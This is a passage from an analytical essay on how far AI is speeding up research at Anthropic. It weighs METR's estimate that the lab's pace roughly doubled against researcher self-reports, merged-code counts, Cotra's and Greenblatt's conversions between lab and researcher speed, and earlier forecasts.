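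If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have risen by 20% without AI's contribution. Progress would then have been $2/1.2 = 1.67$ times as fast as without AI. If the pace rose by 40%, as in the estimate that includes all developers, the same share gives $1.4/1.08 = 1.30$. METR describes the 80% as highly uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

AI seems to contribute mostly through people using it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Outsiders can't check this either, because the details are redacted.

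The assessment also included self-reports from informal Slack polls, which staff answered with emoji reactions. On average, they said that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure is three times the median from the March poll of research staff, though the respondents and polling methods differed. METR's estimate of the lab's pace doesn't depend on these answers and doesn't show whether they were accurate.

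### From the lab's pace to a researcher's speed

The doubling isn't directly comparable to the trial results of 0.84 and 1.26. Becker and colleagues measured time on a task, and Cui and colleagues counted pull requests. METR measured how quickly a benchmark score rises, which also depends on computing power, the number of staff and whether their ideas work.

The baseline also differs. The trials compared work done with access to AI to work done without it, while METR compared one period at Anthropic to an earlier one in which staff already used AI for much of their work. If AI had slowed Anthropic's engineers in early 2025, as it slowed the open-source developers, METR's comparison would not show it, because those months are part of the baseline.

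Researchers probably have to speed up by much more than the lab does. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In this account, models improve because labs train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. Suppose that methods used to supply a share $s$ of progress and that total progress is now $r$ times as fast. Progress in methods must then have become

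$$m = 1 + \frac{r-1}{s}$$

times as fast. For a doubling, $m$ is 3 if methods used to supply half of all progress and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds, which matches the range Cotra considers reasonable.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and AI does nothing to increase computing power, researchers' work has to rise by a factor of $m^2$, or about 6 to 9. Cotra widens this range to between 4 and 9 because the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the lab needs more and more work to keep up the new pace. Cotra's final guess is a factor of about 10. This would mean that every researcher did everything ten times as fast, including reading, thinking and talking, which is a much stronger claim than finishing ten times as many coding tasks.

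Cotra notes that the result is surprisingly close to the 12 in the Slack polls. This agreement only weakly supports the polls, because other reasonable assumptions give very different answers. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which Kwa used to convert researchers' gains into a lab's overall speedup, doubling the lab's overall speed requires researchers to be only about 3.5 times as fast. If that is right, staff who reported 12 overstated their gain more than threefold.

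The conversion also magnifies any error in the estimate of the lab's pace. If the pace rose 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, the formula implies that researchers' work rose 2.1- to 2.6-fold, before the adjustment for harder ideas. If the pace rose 3-fold, the high end, it implies a 16- to 25-fold rise. If METR is right about AI's share, its result therefore makes it hard to believe that AI was slowing the lab's researchers down in October 2026. But the range is too wide to show whether AI made them three times as fast or ten times as fast.

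### Eight times as much code

Anthropic counts merged code per person, which is a closer measure of a researcher's speed. The count was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when, according to Anthropic, Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and it rose more steeply in 2026. By Kwa's reading of the company's chart, it was 2.5 times the earlier level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

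These figures don't rely on anyone's memory, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. Anthropic itself expects the count to overstate the gain. It says that it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one obvious reason to pad the code, though AI may still write longer code than a person would for the same job.

Kwa's correction for longer code comes from ten developers in the slowdown trial who had finished tasks both with and without AI. Because the tasks that allowed AI were chosen at random, the extra lines are unlikely to come from developers using AI on bigger tasks. But the estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines with AI, so the corrected rise in code could be from 3.1-fold to 6.6-fold. By Kwa's square-root formula, a researcher would then produce about 1.8 to 2.6 times as much as before, even if AI helped only with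 code.

This uses a result from the trial other than the slowdown, but the same question of transfer applies because Anthropic's staff now use much newer models. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the recent growth. AI was already writing most of the code when the total was 2.5 times its old level, and the total then more than tripled within two quarters, although the next models did not seem much more verbose. But Kwa concedes that code may become more bloated when people no longer have time to read it.

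Nate Rush, who co-wrote the paper on the slowdown trial, finds a twofold gain for an individual researcher plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single measure. If AI makes code 1.5 times as long and about half of the code is nearly worthless, Rush argues, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's formula would then put the researcher's gain at about 1.6. Rush also points out that Anthropic divides by everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so the average could change because different people are contributing. Kwa considers this unlikely to matter much.

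In 2025 a post on Redwood Research's blog guessed that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. A reader replied that good companies hold developers responsible for the quality of what they submit, so the code merged into the main codebase should not have become so much worse. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's merged code, but the company has not published a measure of that code's value that would settle this.

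Some of the lab's other internal figures have grown even faster. In one recurring test, each new model tries to speed up a piece of training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The lab's overall pace rose far less. The test measures what a model can do with a clearly defined engineering problem, but not how often such a problem holds up research.

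### The forecasts and the outcome

People inside and outside Anthropic had quantified AI's effect before METR published its assessment. Several of their figures describe different things, so only some can be checked against METR's result.

| When | Source | Estimate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic's heavy AI users | Median 2, mean 3.2 | Own productivity |
| February 2026 | Amodei | 1.15 to 1.2 | Total speedup from coding models |
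| March 2026 | Anthropic's research staff | Median about 4 | Own output |
| For 2026 | Greenblatt | 1.15 to 1.3 | Speedup during the year |
| August 2026, public | Anthropic | Below 2 | Speedup of its research |
| August 2026, private | Anthropic | Just below 2 | Speedup of its research |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff, Slack polls | About 12 | Own work |
| October 2026 | METR | About 2 | Pace on well-specified tasks |

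Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks. The private version of the risk report, which METR read, was less definite about the speedup. It gave a central estimate of just below 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2x.

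Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's early measures of progress, given in the private report. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress, actual or expected, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, where AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet the definition of dramatic acceleration, and Cotra argued that it already had.

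Many informed outsiders had expected less. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post written before Mythos Preview was announced, estimated that the speedup for research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic had risen from 1.4 times at the start of 2026 to about 1.6 times. That estimate is of people's speed, so METR's result doesn't directly test it.

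After Anthropic reported its heavy users' estimates in November 2025, Wunan shared a thread whose writer suspected that the numbers were inflated. One commenter in the discussion that followed did not believe the estimates, because the slowdown trial had shown that people overestimate AI's effect on their own work. That inference was reasonable, and METR's assessment does not refute it, since a lab can double its pace in October 2026 even if its staff misjudged their own speed eleven months earlier.

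In February, Amodei's estimate of the overall speedup was about as cautious as Greenblatt's. The company's August estimate was much higher and drew on internal indicators that outsiders did not have. This is evidence for the value of insiders' access to data, but much weaker evidence that an individual researcher's sense of working four or twelve times as fast is accurate.

In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR also objected that the company's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. By METR's later account, that is roughly what happened. METR had identified this gap even though its own staff did not expect much acceleration so soon.

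The close match between Anthropic's private estimate and METR's result is weaker confirmation than it looks, because much of the data and the benchmark index came from Anthropic. METR checked the company's data and kept control of its own conclusions, but if the index overstates the company's recent progress, both estimates could be too high.

Greenblatt's forecast could also prove more accurate than the headline suggests. If the pace doubled, AI's own contribution is a factor of about 1.67, well above the forecast. Using the 1.4 figure that includes all developers, it is 1.30, the top of Greenblatt's range. METR favors the higher figure partly because of evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't yet tell how far off the forecast was.
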